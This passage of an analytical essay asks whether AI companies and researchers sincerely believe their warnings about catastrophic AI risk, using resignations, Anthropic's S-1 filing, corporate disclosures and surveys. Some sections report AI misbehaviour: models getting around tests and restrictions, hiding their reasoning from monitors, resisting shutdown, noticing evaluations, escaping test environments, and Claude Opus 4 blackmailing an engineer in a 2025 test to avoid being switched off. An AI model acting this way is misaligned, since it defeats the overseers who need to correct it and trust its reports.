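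Meta fits the claim that those who warn less also do less. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks talk of extinction is misguided, and the company released the weights of its Llama models while its main competitors kept theirs private. In February 2025 Meta published a policy that allowed for stopping work on a model, but the policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not loss of control. This is roughly what one would expect from people who believe AI is powerful but fear only its misuse by others.

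xAI doesn't fit. Its founder, Elon Musk, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 20 per cent, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language report on an Axios investigation, yet his company's grade was the same as Meta's. So among five American developers, the pattern holds for four. The grades are not independent of the warnings either, since the Institute gave marks for publishing information about risks, and a company that talks a lot about danger will tend to publish more. The comparison makes pure marketing a little less plausible. It also gives an observer a reason to discount Musk's 20 per cent.

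### What people gave up by leaving

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. The company's exit papers barred former employees from criticising it, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. He refused, and told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose them all. After the press reported the clause, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares. He therefore appears to have kept his, but for several weeks he had reason to expect to lose them.

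He could have resigned without risking the money, but he insisted on the right to speak afterwards, which would matter little to someone who had simply had enough of the job. He said OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build human-level AI. That June he helped to organise an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the laboratories for more openness and for protection for whistleblowers. Several people who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

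The record of Jacob Coxon's case is less complete. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that when he left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before he had worked long enough to own his shares. How much they would have been worth isn't clear, but Anthropic was weeks from a record share sale, so leaving then may have been especially expensive. David Sacks suggested that someone orchestrated the resignation, but he would need to explain why Coxon accepted that loss or who made up for it.

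Giving up shares is unusually good evidence that an employee fears AI, because the sacrifice is larger for someone without that fear. In a made-up example, two employees would each lose $2 million of shares that they can't sell for five years. One thinks there is an even chance that humanity won't survive those five years, so the shares are worth half as much to her as to her colleague, who isn't worried. If both also expect AI to make the company far more valuable, both sacrifices grow, but the colleague's is still twice as large.

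Other departures involved no obvious sacrifice. Leike went to Anthropic and continued the same research. Sutskever founded his own company to build safe superintelligence, and investors soon valued it in the billions. Amodei and his six co-founders, who also left OpenAI over safety, now own part of a company worth well over a trillion dollars. Their departures are evidence that they distrusted OpenAI, but people who thought no laboratory could build AI safely would not have gone on to build it themselves. Motives can also be mixed. An Anthropic researcher who announced his departure in February 2026 was leaving partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

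### The larger number who stayed

In June 2025, according to Holod, Axios counted at least ten people, out of the thousands employed at leading AI companies, who had left over serious fears about the technology. Several of them were senior managers.

The number of public resignations does not show that nearly everyone who stayed was unafraid. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 people, 300 think AI might well end in catastrophe. If 2 per cent of these worried employees resign in public each year, and 0.1 per cent of the others do so for reasons that look similar, there would be about seven such resignations a year, six of them from worried people. Each resignation is strong evidence that the person is worried, because worried employees are 20 times as likely to resign in this way. Staying is almost no evidence either way, since 98 per cent of the worried employees and 99.9 per cent of the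 others stay. The number of resignations would be about the same if 600 people were worried but only 1 per cent of them resigned.

Some of the people who stay say openly that they are afraid. Days after Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether it is better to work on it from inside. Amodei writes that he faced the same choice early in his career, when he had to decide whether to work on AI at all, and concluded that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people who build it. An employee who accepts that argument may stay because she is afraid, or may be using it to excuse keeping her salary, and her staying doesn't show which.

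In November 2026 Axios published a fuller account of employees' private views, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Many employees doubted that the strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, and others wanted them to stop training new models.

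Axios's sources gave two main reasons. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get around its tests and restrictions. The most advanced models were also increasingly hiding their reasoning, and some gave explanations that seemed meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who expected that if models became more intelligent than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". None of the export rules and few of the military restrictions express this fear of losing control so directly.

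Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed the fears. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also pointed to its delayed pretraining.

Anonymous sources risk less than Kokotajlo did. People with complaints are also more likely to talk to reporters, so two dozen conversations can't show what share of the staff is worried. Some sources may have had other quarrels with management, since employees also said they feared that executives would put profit before safety. But most of them presumably own shares that would lose value if training halted, and a worker who wanted to advertise the product would be unlikely to tell reporters that nobody can control it. Their account also fits the statement on pacing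 that laboratory employees signed in July. Together, the account and the statement make it very likely that a good number of people in these two companies sincerely believe AI is dangerous, but they don't show that the executives who control the training budget believe it too.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The S-1 includes a list of "risk factors", the things that could reduce the value of the shares. If the final prospectus misstates or omits something important, buyers can sue the company for their losses without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

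Anthropic said in its S-1, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if their makers did not develop and operate them with enough safeguards. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company described the risk as greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or let them replicate or run with a high degree of autonomy.

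The risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in this section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, used 50,400 words for its risk factors, and hardly anyone thinks quantum computers could end civilisation. Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted only 38 of about 250 pages to risk factors. The length mostly reflects how cautious the lawyers were. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share sales, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly list many risks.

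Lawyers have good reason to list many risks, because a short addition to a filing could prevent a lost lawsuit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the list in Anthropic's filing includes the dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation. It also includes the possibility that people come to regard Claude as sentient and regulators then restrict its use, although Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude is sentient. A risk factor is evidence only that somebody thought an event possible enough to mention.

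The wording of a warning to investors is more useful than its length, because a company can protect itself with a vague warning without risking the embarrassment a precise one could bring.

| What Anthropic told investors | How specific it is | Whether a company that believed only in AI's power might write it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence | No probability, date or mechanism | Yes, as insurance against lawsuits |
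| Future models might "resist shutdown" or behave in ways resembling blackmail | Names the behaviour but assigns it to later systems | Yes, if tests had already shown something similar |
| Models may notice when researchers are testing them (September draft) | Admits a weakness in Anthropic's own safety tests | Less readily, because customers and regulators rely on those tests |
| Four models reached real computer systems outside their tests | Past events, with their durations | Yes, because leaving them out would be dangerous |
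| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by more than a month | A past decision, with its length | Yes, since the reason given was theft |

The statement closest to expressing a belief in AI's danger is the vaguest, while the most specific statements describe events that had already happened, which the law would have pushed any company to include.

In one respect the filing is milder than what Anthropic had already published. In a 2025 test, researchers gave the model Claude Opus 4 invented emails showing that it was about to be switched off and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model repeatedly tried to blackmail him, Holod notes. The S-1 linked such behaviour to future systems and did not claim that Claude behaves this way now, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. The milder wording is defensible because the researchers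 had built the test to provoke bad behaviour, but it is also what one would expect if the lawyers wanted to mention the danger without frightening investors.

Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the filing understates what Anthropic's leaders believe. That counts against the cynical view that the company warns of doom to excite investors, since a company doing that would have put the warnings at the front of the document it wrote for them.

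Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of business risks such as regulation. It argued that risk factors exist to tell investors how they might lose money, and that securities law has no settled language for an event so severe that investment losses would hardly matter. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic warned that a serious accident anywhere in the industry could bring a public backlash and sweeping rules that would hurt its business, but it also stated the existential risk outright, which the site had thought less likely.

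Anthropic may have disclosed the danger partly because Hubinger, one of its research leaders, had publicly given his own estimate of it. According to the same commentary, the company would have contradicted him if it had played the danger down. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that people "within our organization" have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk. That sentence is true whatever the executives believe, and it protects the company from a lawsuit based on what its staff have said. The S-1 is therefore fairly good evidence that some people at Anthropic have this fear, but weaker evidence that the people who signed it do.

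Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in Anthropic's filing as recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims that it will lose to competitors without this. Anthropic also warned in the filing that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and could progress faster than the company's ability to evaluate them. Five weeks later Amodei asked Congress for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Pursuing the plan while asking for limits is compatible with his view that stopping alone would achieve little, but it shows that Anthropic has not given up the activity its leaders describe as most dangerous.

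Anthropic's unusual structure is harder to interpret. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and generally elect most of the company's directors. Founders who cared only about money would have little reason to create such a trust. But the founders also gave themselves a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, as founders of technology companies often do. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its members look more like a good corporate board than a safety board.

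### What large companies leave out

Comparing Anthropic's wording with that of similar companies can help show whether it is boilerplate. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They gathered 539 documents, including every company's annual report, used a language model to find passages that mentioned any of 24 AI risks, and had people check the results.

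Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The most commonly acknowledged risk was discrimination, at 41 per cent. Only two companies mentioned misalignment, and none mentioned the risk that a race between developers makes them careless. Of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two misalignment.

So lawyers do not automatically add loss of control to documents. Most large AI developers had not mentioned it anywhere the researchers looked, including their websites, so Anthropic's decision to do so is somewhat informative. But the comparison is imperfect, because Saeri and colleagues collected nearly all their documents in January and February 2026, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and lawyers may since have become more careful. An established company's annual report also gets less scrutiny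 than the prospectus for a record share sale. Anthropic and OpenAI are missing from the sample because they had no listed shares when the documents were collected.

Silence is poor evidence that a company's leaders see no danger. Companies rarely mention risks that they expect other people to bear, and human extinction is the extreme case. Saeri and colleagues compared the documents with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts and found no relationship between a risk's severity and how many companies acknowledged it. The rank correlation was −0.16, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. Companies tended to mention risks that could get them sued. The documents therefore show more about companies' liability than about their leaders' beliefs, and the same caution applies to the longer and franker list in the S-1.

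### Researchers with less at stake

Surveys of academic researchers help to test whether the fear inside the laboratories is limited to people who profit from AI, because academics have no shares to sell or lose. AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has surveyed them repeatedly. It published its survey of 1,580 researchers in 2026 but collected the answers in 2024, so respondents could not have been reacting to the accidents of 2026.

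The survey before that one shows how much wording matters. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked different groups slightly different questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

| What the question asked for | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future advances in AI cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
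| The chance that they cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the estimate for extinction through loss of control should be no higher than the estimate for extinction from AI overall. The median was twice as high, apparently because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

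Another survey asked AI researchers for their main worry about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. This figure and the AI Impacts medians do not refute each other, because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly spread disinformation and has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity can consistently name disinformation as her main worry. Asking for a main worry invites people to think of what is likely or already happening. It also allows only one answer, so a fear that everyone ranked second would score zero. The AI Impacts questions mention extinction and ask for a number, so someone who has barely thought about it may write 5 per cent because zero seems overconfident.

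Wording explains only part of the tension. A 5 per cent chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a researcher who believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would put few others above it. Most researchers must therefore rank dangers some other way or not firmly believe the 5 per cent figure. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some chief executives accept the danger in the abstract without picturing it. If the professors do the same, that would explain how they rank it.

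The 272 experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Their definition of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005, so a person could agree with them about every risk and still think it absurd that AI might kill everyone.
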